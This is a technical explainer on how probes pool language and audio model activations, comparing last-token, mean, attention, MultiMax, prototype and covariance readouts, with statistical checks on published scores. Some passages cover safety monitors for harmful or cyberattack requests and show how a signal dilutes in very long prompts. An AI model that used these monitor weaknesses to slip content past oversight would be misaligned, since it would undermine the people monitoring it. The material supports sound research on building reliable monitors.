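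Averaging helped less with the caption in the prompt. The mean over the prompt's tokens gave an alignment of 0.184, about the same as the best individual tokens near its end. In the nearest-neighbour test, the mean of the caption's tokens gave an overlap of 7.8 per cent, slightly better than the 6.2 per cent from its last token. So the large gain came from averaging text the model had generated, and may not apply to a probe that reads a user's message.

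### Does averaging alone explain the gain?

Averaging reduces random variation, which might raise the alignment score even if the tokens contained no complementary information. To test this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the mean activations 100 times and measured the alignment each time. The original mean scored higher than the noisy versions with the correct caption-image pairs, but not with shuffled pairs. They conclude that noise reduction alone can't explain why averaging helps.

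The test shows that averaging doesn't create alignment where there is no real relationship. This check is useful because noise can raise ordinary CKA, which is why they used the debiased version. But the test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that every token contains the same information about the scene plus its own noise. The mean would then also beat its noisy versions on the correct pairs and lose its advantage on shuffled ones.

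Other results support their view that different tokens hold complementary information. They divided each generated text into thirds, averaged each third, and tried 210 ways of weighting the three averages. A blend aligned better than any single third, and the same happened with mathematics problems, science questions and protein descriptions. Blending three independent runs of the same prompt also helped. These results don't settle the matter, because blending noisy copies of the same information would also improve alignment.

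The clearest evidence that averaging can combine complementary information comes from captions for three different regions of the same image. A blend of the three resulting vectors beat each one alone, as expected when each describes a different part of the scene. This result doesn't show how much of the gain from averaging within a single text comes from combining different content. Averaging over prompt tokens did not help, which is some evidence against the idea that averaging helps only by reducing noise. However, early prompt tokens can't draw on the rest of the caption, which could cancel the benefit of reducing noise.

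### When the evidence arrives at the end

Last-token readout has a clear advantage when the label depends on the final token. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) contains an extreme example. The probes use pairs of texts that make the same claim but end in "Yes" or "No", and read the difference between the two versions' activations. Causal attention makes every activation before the final token identical in the two versions. For a text of L tokens, the difference between their means is therefore

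mean(Yes) − mean(No) = (h_L(Yes) − h_L(No)) / L

The mean adds no information here and only divides the difference by the number of tokens, which is 10 for a ten-token claim and 40 for a forty-token one. A last-token difference of a given size is therefore smaller in the probe's input when the claim is longer.

Switching to the final token raised the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe by 0.022. It also lowered the share of statements that the probe labelled true in Geometry of Truth, a collection of true and false statements, from 66 to 55 per cent. Any probe on pairs of this kind will have the same problem, because it results from causal attention rather than from a particular model.

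Sadeghi and Becker's true-or-false texts, which end with the answer being judged, are a less extreme case.

### Asking the model for the concept

A prompt can also make the last token informative. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, they tested it on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

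One linear probe for violence was trained on prompts that ended with a yes-or-no question about whether the preceding passage contained violence. The probe read the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The correct next token then depends on whether the passage contains violence, so next-token training encourages the model to represent that information where the probe reads it.

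Prompted probes beat last-token probes without the question, especially with few labelled examples. They also generalised fairly well from English to other languages. Comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but probes could beat it with enough training data. On incorrect factual answers, even probes without the question beat it by a wide margin. The activations can therefore contain information about the label that the model's own answer doesn't reflect.

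Adding the question before the passage as well as after it gave only a small further improvement. Placing it only after the passage saves computation, because a monitor can process the passage once and then add a short question for each category. The method still needs more computation than an ordinary probe, which can reuse the activations from the original conversation.

In contrast to the SynTheory results, Tillman and Mossing found that averaging did substantially worse than the last token, though they give no figures. They scaled every activation to the same norm before averaging, so this wasn't quite ordinary mean pooling. Many of their moderation passages had hundreds of tokens, and a threat or insult may take up only a few of them.

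Probes could read film-review sentiment from the last token even without a question. Tillman and Mossing also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens worked well for the other tasks, but with few labelled reviews this method did worse than last-token probes. Reading the features only at the last token improved the result. They infer that the last token holds most of the sentiment signal and that the other tokens mainly add noise. On PoolBench's longer film reviews, the last token beat the mean on Llama but not on Gemma, so its advantage doesn't hold for every model or dataset.

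The last token may also be enough when a concept is easy to detect. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, last-token readout scored highest on environmental content, where all the activation-based methods did well. The researchers suggest that on such an easy task, the last token alone may summarize the sentence well enough.

### Training the last position to hold the label

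A last-token probe on a frozen model can use only what the last position already contains. Fine-tuning, which continues training the model on a new task, can change that. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, trained Llama-3.2-3B to classify patents. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small matrices added throughout the model, along with a classifier on the pooled activation. They used two datasets, the first with five classes and the second with 14 categories, several of which can apply to the same patent.

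They trained the model using each pooling rule, with four random seeds. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model predicts.

| Rule | Five classes | 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Mean | 0.864 | 0.851 |
| Max | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Trainable token before the text | 0.301 | 0.000 |

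The last token and the mean are within 0.015 of each other, and each scores higher once. This difference may mean little, because separate training runs can differ by far more. With the last token and the same settings, the score on the 14 categories is 0.866 in this comparison but 0.785 in the paper's main results. The comparison suggests that training can adapt the activations to either readout, which would make the choice less important than it is for a frozen model.

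The trainable token fails because Yousefiramandi and Cooney placed it before the text, where causal attention prevents it from drawing on any of the words that follow. If the classifier reads that position, its input is the same for every patent, however long the training lasts. This is a more basic problem than the one they suggest, which is that a new token can't gather enough information within the available training.

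Training doesn't always close the gap between the mean and the last token. *M3DR* (2025) describes versions of the vision-language model Gemma 3 that find document pages to answer a query. The version with last-token readout scored 49.3 out of 100 for how well it ranked the top five results, while the version with mean pooling scored 35.9. The researchers suggest that the model already concentrates its summary in the final token. This task requires vectors that are comparable across queries and pages of very different lengths, so it is a harder test of pooling than choosing among five classes.

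### Instruments at MusicGen's last time step

Last-token readout worked well in an earlier study of MusicGen. In *SMITIN*, Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) wanted to steer the model towards adding particular instruments, and they used probes to monitor when it had succeeded. The probes read from individual attention heads, which run in parallel and each compute their own attention weights. The large MusicGen has 48 layers with 32 heads each, 1,536 in total, and each head outputs only 64 numbers per position.

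They trained a separate logistic probe on every head, using only its output at the last time step of a three-second clip. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each part of the recording. "Melody" is a version of MusicGen that can also take a tune as input, and ConvNeXt is a network trained specifically to recognise instruments.

| Part | MusicGen small | MusicGen medium | MusicGen large | MusicGen melody | ConvNeXt |
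|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocals | 92.5% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
| Bass | 91.6% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Drums | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Other | 87.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% | 87.9% | 93.2% |

On drums, 64 numbers from one moment are about as good as the specialised network. These accuracies are probably a little too high, because Koo and colleagues chose the best of hundreds of heads for each part, apparently by test performance. (The 85.7 also looks like a misprint, since the paper's average for the large model implies about 87.7.)

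In a separate test with equal numbers of clips with and without each instrument, the best heads averaged 85.1 per cent across drums, bass, guitar and piano, where chance is 50. Guitar and piano were harder than drums and bass. With only one minute of training audio, the average was still 79.1 per cent.

Koo and colleagues' dataset helps to explain this success. They removed the passages in which the target instrument was silent, so the instrument usually sounded at or near the end of the positive clips, and the probe didn't need information from two seconds earlier.

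In one recording, the drums stop after 3.5 seconds. The probes' predictions stayed close to 1 until then and dropped afterwards, so the probes seem to detect whether drums are playing now, rather than whether they have occurred anywhere in the clip. This helps with steering, because the system can stop intervening once the instrument has appeared. But a probe like this, read only at the last token, would miss drums that played only in the first half of a ten-second clip.

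Koo and colleagues also read the last time step of 29-second clips for genre, key, emotion and general tagging. Their scores were typically lower than those Castellon and colleagues got from Jukebox by averaging over time. Koo and colleagues suggest that Jukebox's larger size may be the reason. Using only the last time step could also have contributed, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

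### What the mean loses

Mean pooling has the opposite weakness because it includes positions that come before the evidence. An ascending C Lydian scale first differs from C Ionian at the fourth note. If the seven notes are equally long, about 43 per cent of the positions come before that note and add nothing to the difference between the classes. The difference in the mean is therefore at most 57 per cent of the average difference over the later positions. If the deciding note came in the last 10 of 200 positions, this limit would be 5 per cent.

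The same dilution affects a brief signal anywhere in the sequence, such as one insult in a long message.

Later tokens can also make the mean worse. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B texts that another model, OLMo3-7B, had written in response to the same captions. As they averaged over more of each text, alignment with the images first rose and then fell, whereas it kept rising with Qwen3's own texts. In one text, OLMo3 placed the Dublin power station in Ontario. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tokens conflict with what Qwen3 has learned about the subject, and the mean gives them the same weight as accurate ones.

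## Learning which tokens to read

Mean pooling gives every position the same weight, even those that come before the deciding information, and last-token readout uses only the last position. An attention probe instead learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each position.

### How an attention probe sets its weights

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe learns two vectors, a query q and a value vector v, each as long as one activation. It turns the activations h₁ to h_T into a single score s in three steps:

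1. **Score each position:** aₜ = q · hₜ
2. **Turn the scores into weights with a softmax:** wₜ = exp(aₜ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_T)), so the weights are positive and sum to one.
3. **Read the weighted average with a linear probe:** s = v · (Σ wₜhₜ) + b

The last step is the same as Σ wₜ(v · hₜ) + b, a weighted average of per-token scores. The query determines how much weight each token gets, and the value vector v determines each token's score. For MusicGen large, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates, the probe has 4,097 parameters, compared with 2,049 for a linear probe on the mean.

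Mean pooling and last-token readout are both special cases of this method. If q is zero, every position scores 0 and gets a weight of 1/T, which is mean pooling. Last-token readout requires scores that rise steeply with position. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, allows for this by adding a learned slope p, so that aₜ = q · hₜ + pt. As p grows, the weight on the final position approaches 1.

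In this constructed example with four tokens, the first coordinate of each activation gives the token's relevance, and the second gives the evidence for or against the concept. The value vector is (0, 1) and b is 0, so the value depends only on the second coordinate.

| Token | Activation | Weight with q = (0, 0) | Weight with q = (1, 0) | Weight with q = (0, 0) and p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
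| 2 | (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.007 |
| 4 | (0, −2) | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| **Probe's score** | | **0** | **1.84** | **−1.97** |

With a threshold of 0, the mean score falls on the threshold, the last token gives a "no", and the learned query gives a "yes" because it puts most of the weight on the third token.

The same query would give the third token a much smaller share of the weight in a longer text. That token scores 2 higher than the others, so it gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of each other token. Its share of the total is 0.71 among four tokens but only 0.036 among 200. To get half the total weight in a text of T tokens, a single token must score ln(T − 1) higher than the others, which is about 5.3 for 200 tokens and 13.8 for a million.

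### EleutherAI's comparison

Kantamneni et al. and McKenzie et al. had already used attention probes in 2025, and McKenzie et al. found these probes at least as good as every other kind they tried. EleutherAI added the slope and allowed several heads. Each head has its own query, slope and value vector, so one head can give most weight to the start of a text and another to its end. The probe adds up the heads' outputs. With eight heads and 2,048 coordinates, it has about 33,000 parameters.

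EleutherAI took activations from three layers in each of two small language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. One group of datasets, from the MOSAIC project, covers tasks such as sorting banking queries, news articles, product reviews and jailbreak prompts. The other group consists of the datasets from Gurnee and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that have one label per text. For both groups, EleutherAI trained on 80 per cent of the examples, tested on the other 20 per cent, and used cross-validation on the training examples to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights.

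Mean pooling generally did better than last-token readout on the MOSAIC datasets, but generally did worse on the Haystack datasets.

The attention probes did about as well as whichever simple rule worked best on each dataset. On MOSAIC, eight heads beat the mean in most cases, while a single head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On Haystack, even one head beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token.

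As the number of heads grew, they also spread their weight more evenly over the tokens. This is some evidence that extra heads help by combining several broad averages rather than by each finding one crucial token. However, some single-head probes picked out recognisable words. On a dataset of short biographies, the probe put its weight on words related to gender.

### Why a more general probe can lose

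An attention probe can do worse than last-token readout even though it includes last-token readout as a special case. Including it guarantees only that the best attention probe fits the training data at least as well as the best last-token probe. Training may not find that attention probe, and even if it does, the probe may do worse on new texts.

Any deficit of the attention probes may come partly from how EleutherAI trained them. It trained them for 500 steps with AdamW, a form of gradient descent. A linear probe on a fixed average has a convex loss, and EleutherAI trained these probes for 2,000 steps with L-BFGS, a method that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. The mean probes did worse when EleutherAI trained them with AdamW too, and the eight-head probe then beat them every time.

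An attention probe's loss is not convex, because the query and value vector depend on each other. EleutherAI starts with q at zero, so training begins from mean pooling, and with a random v. The direction in which q first moves the score upwards is

(1/T) Σ (v · hₜ)(hₜ − h̄)

where h̄ is the mean activation. This depends on v, which is still arbitrary at that point, so two runs can end up reading different tokens. Each token's influence on training is also proportional to its current weight. Once a head has put nearly all its weight on one position, the others can do little to correct it.

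Learning which tokens to read is harder with limited data. A label applies to a whole text, so it doesn't show which of the text's 200 or 500 tokens was responsible. With few examples, some irrelevant token will separate the training texts by chance, and a learned query can come to favor that token. Mean pooling can't make this mistake because it weights every token equally.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) evaluates probes that monitor six models for harmful content, using features that describe each activation by its angles to 600 reference activations. On these features, attention pooling had a consistently lower AUROC than a matched linear probe on the mean, even with stronger regularisation. The paper attributes this to the rarity of positive evidence, which gives the probe little training signal for finding the tokens that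 carry it. Rarity can't be the full explanation, however, because attention pooling performed almost as well as the mean when the probes used ordinary activations from a single model.

Averaging the scores of several trained probes can reduce the differences between runs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains each attention probe from three random starting points and averages the scores, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

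### MultiMax and very long prompts

Texts much longer than those in the training set cause a different problem. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests, mostly on prompts under 10,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000. They made the long prompts by placing a request before, after or inside a large amount of code.

On such prompts, taking the mean dilutes the request severely, since 100 tokens make up one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. Softmax weights reduce this dilution, but it returns as prompts get longer. A token that scores 6.9 above the rest gets about half the total weight among 1,000 tokens but about a thousandth among a million, and training on short prompts doesn't push the probe to learn a larger gap.

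The MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. A small feed-forward network first turns each activation into a vector yₜ. Each of H heads then takes its highest score over all positions, and the probe adds these up:

s = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Adding harmless tokens can't lower this score, but it can raise it if one of them happens to score highly. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise that takes the highest attention-weighted average across all windows of ten consecutive tokens. This reduces the effect of a single misread token, and a long prompt still doesn't dilute the signal.

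The combined error in this table covers nine kinds of test prompt, short and long. It weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
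| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

MultiMax misses almost no attacks, but it raises so many more false alarms than the ordinary attention probe that its combined error is higher. With 20 heads, it flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. This fits the earlier calculation that a maximum tends to rise with length even without a signal. The windowed probe misses slightly more attacks than MultiMax but raises far fewer false alarms, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

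They report that MultiMax also handles long prompts better than a feed-forward probe averaged over tokens, but their main results give error rates only for a linear probe averaged that way. They also write that softmax attention causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe raised none and missed most of the attacks.

The threshold probably contributes to these errors, because Kramár and colleagues set it on short prompts, and both averages and maxima shift with length.

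Training on long prompts also fixes the attention probe, but it took 22 times as much compute. Ordinary attention probes did very well on public datasets where the test texts resembled the training texts. Attention pooling is therefore reasonable for SynTheory's clips, which all last four seconds, but risky for a monitor that may have to process texts a hundred times longer than its training examples.

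The random starting point affected the error less than the probe's design did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered the combined error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical run. The best design had an error of 2.5 per cent in a typical run, against 6.4 per cent for the linear probe on the mean.

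### Sounds that a summary token misses

A single position can fall short even without causal attention. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) studied audio transformers in which every position can draw on every other. These models cut a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy by time and frequency, into patches with one activation each. A ten-second clip gives 64 × 8 = 512 patches. The models also have a summary token, and the usual linear probe reads only that token.

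The models learned mainly by filling in hidden parts of spectrograms, which rewards encoding detailed information about each patch. In a visualised example from the model EAT, the summary token's attention was spread thinly over the clip in the later layers. A short, quiet sound in a busy street recording can then leave little trace in that token.

Attention pooling over the patches can recover such a sound, but it still has to fit every sound in the clip into one vector. Rauch and colleagues propose comparing the patches with a set of learned prototypes instead. A prototype pⱼ is a vector whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and its score is its best match anywhere in the clip:

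sⱼ = maxₜ cos(pⱼ, hₜ)

A linear layer turns the prototype scores into a score for each class. One prototype can respond to a dog in the third second and another to a siren in the eighth, without either lowering the other's score. The method resembles MultiMax, except that it compares directions and passes each maximum to the final layer separately instead of summing them.

The table shows results on a small version of AudioSet, a collection of audio clips that can each have several labels. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how highly the probe ranks the clips that contain each sound. A perfect score is 100. The last column is the share of the gap in score between the summary token and full fine-tuning that the prototypes close.

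| Model | Summary token | Attention pooling | Prototypes | Full fine-tuning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MAE | 8.4 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 37.1 | 48% |
| ASiT | 18.4 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 38.6 | 13% |
| BEATs | 24.7 | 21.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 48% |
| EAT | 17.3 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 40.2 | 63% |
| SSLAM | 17.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 | 40.9 | 58% |

Rauch and colleagues highlight the 63 per cent for EAT, the highest of the five. Across five general audio datasets and six models, prototypes beat the summary token by 14.4 points on average and the best attention pooling by 4.6. On bird recordings, with only 64 training examples per class, they beat the summary token by 12.2 points.

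On each of two datasets with a single label per clip, attention pooling beat the prototypes in three of the five models. One weighted average seems to be enough when there is only one sound to find. SynTheory's clips also have one label each, so prototypes may help less there.

The summary token is a weak baseline for A-MAE and BEATs, which had no training objective for it. Rauch and colleagues did not test a plain mean over the patches. The closest method they tested keeps the eight frequency bands separate and pools only over time, with no learned weights. With EAT, it scored 26.5 on AudioSet, slightly above attention pooling's 26.1. Much of the improvement over the summary token may therefore come from reading all the patches, regardless of how they are combined.

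The readout also changed the models' ranking. Averaged over the general audio datasets, ASiT fell from second of six with the summary token to last with prototypes, while SSLAM rose to second.

The number of parameters grows with the number of classes. With ten classes and 20 prototypes per class, the prototypes have 200 × 768 = 153,600 coordinates, compared with more than 1.18 million parameters for some attention-pooling heads. But AudioSet has 527 classes, so even ten prototypes per class have about 4 million coordinates, plus 2.8 million weights in the final layer. After training, each prototype coordinate needs only one bit of storage.

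### Covariance pooling

All the weighted averages so far measure how strongly each coordinate is active, but not whether two coordinates are active at the same token. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) addresses this limitation for models of DNA. For example, some proteins bind to an RNA molecule only if a certain sequence sits exactly on a loop. If one coordinate marks the sequence and another marks the loop, the mean is the same whether or not the sequence is on the loop.

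Covariance pooling averages the products of coordinates instead. With the activations as the rows of a table X, it computes

C = (1/T) XᵀX

so the entry for coordinates i and j is the average of their product over all tokens. In the earlier example of piano and flute, the clip where both play together and the clip where they take turns have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). The average product of the two coordinates is 0.5 in the first clip and 0 in the second, so a linear probe on C can separate them. Shuffling the tokens leaves C unchanged, so like the mean it preserves order only as far as the activations themselves encode it. (Despite the name, the method does not subtract the mean, which brought no improvement in Goodfire's tests.)

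With thousands of coordinates, C would have millions of entries. The probe therefore learns two projections, L and R, each of which reduces an activation to k numbers, and computes the k × k table (1/T)(XL)ᵀ(XR). A linear layer takes this table as input. For D coordinates and one yes-or-no label, the probe has about 2Dk + k² parameters.

Goodfire compared covariance pooling with mean pooling on the DNA model NTv3, in what it describes as small-scale checks. Covariance pooling raised R² by 52.9 per cent when predicting measurements of gene regulation, and AUC by 8.4 per cent when predicting what genes do. Both are relative gains, so the first could be a small absolute change from a low baseline.

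In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models that forecast news events. Their probes predict whether a model's forecast will be correct. For an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, they chose a covariance probe with k = 64. With 4,096 coordinates, this probe has about 528,000 parameters, roughly 65 times as many as a one-head attention probe.

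The covariance probe improved calibration for this forecaster, meaning how well the probabilities match the actual frequencies. Attention probes separated correct from incorrect forecasts about as well but were persistently overconfident. The covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.756, and its probabilities were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The model's own written probabilities had an almost identical AUROC, 0.758, but were off by 9.3 points.

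The advantage did not extend to every model. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.768 for a mean-pooled probe at a nearby layer. On the larger GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues' main result came from an attention probe with an AUROC of 0.783, though a linear probe was slightly better calibrated. For mathematics problems, they used the last token before the final answer, which gave AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.929 on two versions of Qwen3-8B.

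### Choosing tokens and layers together

Every probe so far reads from one layer, chosen on validation data. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (ACL 2026), Meyoyan and Del Corro let the probe learn which layers to use as well. The probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines those vectors into a single vector and passes it to a linear layer.

The table compares three ways of combining activations, first across the tokens in each layer and then across layers, in Llama-3.2-3B. Direct pooling takes a mean or maximum at both stages. The scoring gate is a simple form of attention with one learned query for each layer and one more for combining the layers. The third method uses multi-head self-attention, which also mixes information between tokens before pooling.

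| Task | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (F1) | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| Toxic prompts, trained on other data (F1) | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Harmful prompts, mixed sources (F1) | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Six emotions (accuracy, %) | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| Film reviews (accuracy, %) | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Trainable parameters | about 3,000 | about 100,000 | about 35 million |

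The order was the same for toxic prompts on two larger models. The gains are large on toxicity and emotion but only about one point on film reviews, where pooling already works well.

Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the improvement mainly to where the probe reads rather than to its size. The scoring gate's results partly support this, since it gains 7 to 15 points on toxicity and emotion with few parameters. But self-attention adds 350 times as many parameters as the gate has, and it computes new combinations of tokens instead of only selecting them. Its extra accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what the model represents, as with Hewitt and Liang's large feed-forward probes.

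The gate can't select very sharply either. It passes each score through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. A single token among 200 can get at most 3.6 per cent of the weight. The gate must therefore work by shifting weight between large groups of tokens, or by favouring some layers over others. One of the 29 sets of activations (28 layers and the input vectors) can get up to 21 per cent of the weight. Meyoyan and Del Corro did not test the gate on a single well-chosen layer, so their results don't separate the effect of weighting tokens from that of weighting layers.

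In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) trained attention to combine two vectors from every layer of an image model, the summary token and the mean of the image patches. Across 20 datasets and nine models, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.54 percentage points over a linear probe on the final summary token. Attention over only the final layer's two vectors gained about 1.8 points, so most of the improvement came from the extra layers.

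Attention over all the patches of the final layer gained 5.3 points on average, almost as much as combining layers, but the sizes of the gains differed by task. Attention did better where small details matter, gaining 30.3 points on reading house numbers, compared with 27.3 for combining layers. It did slightly worse than the plain linear probe on three datasets of everyday scenes, pets and photographs from different countries, while combining layers improved on the linear probe on all 20 datasets.

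The number of parameters in Ciernik and colleagues' attention probe grows with the square of the activation's width, but not with the number of layers. By their formulas, the probe has about 4.7 million parameters for activations with 768 coordinates, which is enough to overfit. On a dataset of tissue images for detecting cancer, it gained 2.9 points, while a linear probe on the same vectors from all layers, joined end to end, gained 5.3.

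## Checking a result and finding the fault

Published comparisons of readouts often change several things at once. Zhao and colleagues' linear probe differs from their mean-pooled RFM in the type of probe, the tuning and possibly the pooling rule. Meyoyan and Del Corro's gate learned the weights for tokens and layers together. A crossed experiment, which tries every combination of the choices, can separate their effects.

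### A crossed comparison

To measure how well MusicGen large represents SynTheory's scales, you could test every combination of two probes (linear and feed-forward), three pooling rules (the last token, the mean, and the means of four segments kept in order) and six layers spread through the model, which makes 36 combinations. Running each clip through the model once gives the activations for all of them, and you need to keep only the last activation and the four segment means at each layer. At two bytes per number, this takes about 1.9 gigabytes for the whole dataset, compared with 76 gigabytes for the activations at every position.

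Everything else should stay the same: the training, validation and test clips, the random seeds, and the number of settings tried for each combination. The settings may differ, since a penalty that suits averaged activations may not suit single ones. For each pair of probe and pooling rule, the layer and settings should be chosen on the validation clips. The six chosen probes should then be run once on the test clips. Any single winner should also be chosen on the validation clips, because the highest of six test scores is usually a little inflated.

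The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Probe | Last token | Mean | Four segments in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Feed-forward | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The main effect of a choice is its average effect over the other choices. The feed-forward probe averages 0.79 and the linear probe 0.40, so the main effect of the probe is 0.39. The main effect of switching from the last token to the mean is 0.225.

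But the switch adds 0.35 with the feed-forward probe and only 0.10 with the linear one, so that second figure isn't accurate for either probe. The difference of 0.25 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other. Here it would suggest that the mean contains much more information about the scale than the last token does, but mostly in a form that a linear probe can't use.

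An interaction also makes incomplete comparisons ambiguous. Suppose a paper reported only the linear probe on the last token (0.30) and the feed-forward probe on the mean (0.90). Pooling accounts for 0.10 of the 0.60 gap if you change it first, but 0.35 if you change the probe first, and the probe accounts for the rest in each case.

The four-segment rule also gives the probe four times as many inputs, which complicates the comparison. A random projection could equalise the sizes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a control that multiplies each activation by a random matrix to compress it to 64 numbers, then trains the same classifier on the same splits. Compressing the four segments to 2,048 numbers in the same way would show whether they still have an advantage when the input sizes are equal.

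Comparisons between models also need a common readout. For several label-free measures of layer quality, Kanatas and colleagues averaged over time in some models but used the final position in MusicGen and the other step-by-step generators. Differences in these measures between the two groups could therefore come from the readout as well as the models.

### Sampling error in the published scores

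A test set is a sample, so a probe's accuracy on it varies by chance. If the clips are independent, an accuracy of p on n clips has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the difference between two accuracies from separate tests is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Chance can easily explain a difference smaller than about twice that standard error.

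The next table applies this to Zhao and colleagues' mean-pooled RFM and Wei and colleagues' feed-forward probe, assuming that both were tested on 15 per cent of each dataset. Memory limits may, however, have reduced the RFM's test set for progressions.

| Concept | Test clips | RFM | Feed-forward | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,490 | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.013 | 1.3 |
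| Intervals | 5,962 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Scales | 2,318 | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.007 | 6.9 |
| Chords | 1,987 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.004 | 1.4 |
| Chord progressions | 3,146 | 0.943 | 0.901 | 0.007 | 6.2 |
| Time signatures | 180 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.031 | 0.2 |

Between the two probes, only the differences on scales and progressions are larger than chance would easily produce. On time signatures, for example, the probes got about 162 and 163 of the 180 clips right. The gaps between mean pooling and last-token readout are much less likely to be due to chance. For the same six concepts, they range from more than 3 standard errors on time signatures to almost 40 on intervals.

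However, SynTheory's clips are not independent. The 2,318 scale clips contain only 168 melodies, with about 14 clips each. If a probe got either all versions of a melody right or all of them wrong, the test would effectively have only 168 observations. The standard error of the difference on scales would rise to 0.028, and the RFM's lead would be less than two standard errors.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. If each melody has m clips whose errors have correlation r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. For r = 0.2, the RFM's lead on scales is 3.6 standard errors. The gap of 0.410 between mean pooling and the last token would still be almost ten standard errors in the worst case.

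None of these figures include variation from training. A different seed, split or hyperparameter search could change either score, so the crossed design repeats each combination with several seeds.

### Comparing two probes on the same clips

If two probes take the same test, you can compare them clip by clip. Clips that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b clips are right only for the first probe and c only for the second, it computes

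z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance.

On notes, the feed-forward probe's accuracy is 0.866 and the RFM's is 0.850, a difference of 24 clips. If the feed-forward probe were right and the RFM wrong on 64 clips, and the reverse were true on 40, z would be 24/√104 = 2.4 and the difference would be significant. If the counts were 194 and 170, z would be only 1.3, about the same as in the unpaired calculation. Telling which case applies requires each probe's prediction for each clip on the same test set, not just the published accuracies.

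McNemar's test also assumes that clips are independent. If they are related, you can resample whole melodies instead. For each sample, you draw 168 melodies at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference in accuracy using all the test clips from each melody drawn. After a thousand samples, the middle 95 per cent of the differences gives a range for the true difference. The same method works for AUROC and R².

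### Keeping related examples in one split

Splitting related examples between the training and test sets also causes problems. Kanatas and colleagues warn that in music datasets, having the same artist in both sets can substantially distort the results. A probe might recognise the artist's sound and use it to guess the genre.

SynTheory's time-signature clips are an extreme case of overlap between training and test data. There are 120 combinations of time signature, click sound and reverb, each with ten different start times. A random split puts about seven of each ten in the training set, so nearly every test clip has close copies there. Jukebox's perfect score on time signatures may be partly due to this overlap. Holding out one of the five click sounds would give 240 test clips with a click sound absent from training.

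Which group of examples to hold out depends on what you want to claim. For scales, holding out 14 of the 92 instruments gives 2,352 test clips and tests whether the probe works on new sounds. Holding out two of the twelve root notes gives 2,576 clips and tests whether it works on new melodies. A probe that had memorised the 168 melodies could pass the first test and fail the second. Failing the second wouldn't prove that MusicGen lacks the concept, though, because the probe would have had no examples of how the activations represent those two roots.

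The validation clips need the same grouping as the test clips. Otherwise, the search over settings will favour whichever probe memorises best.

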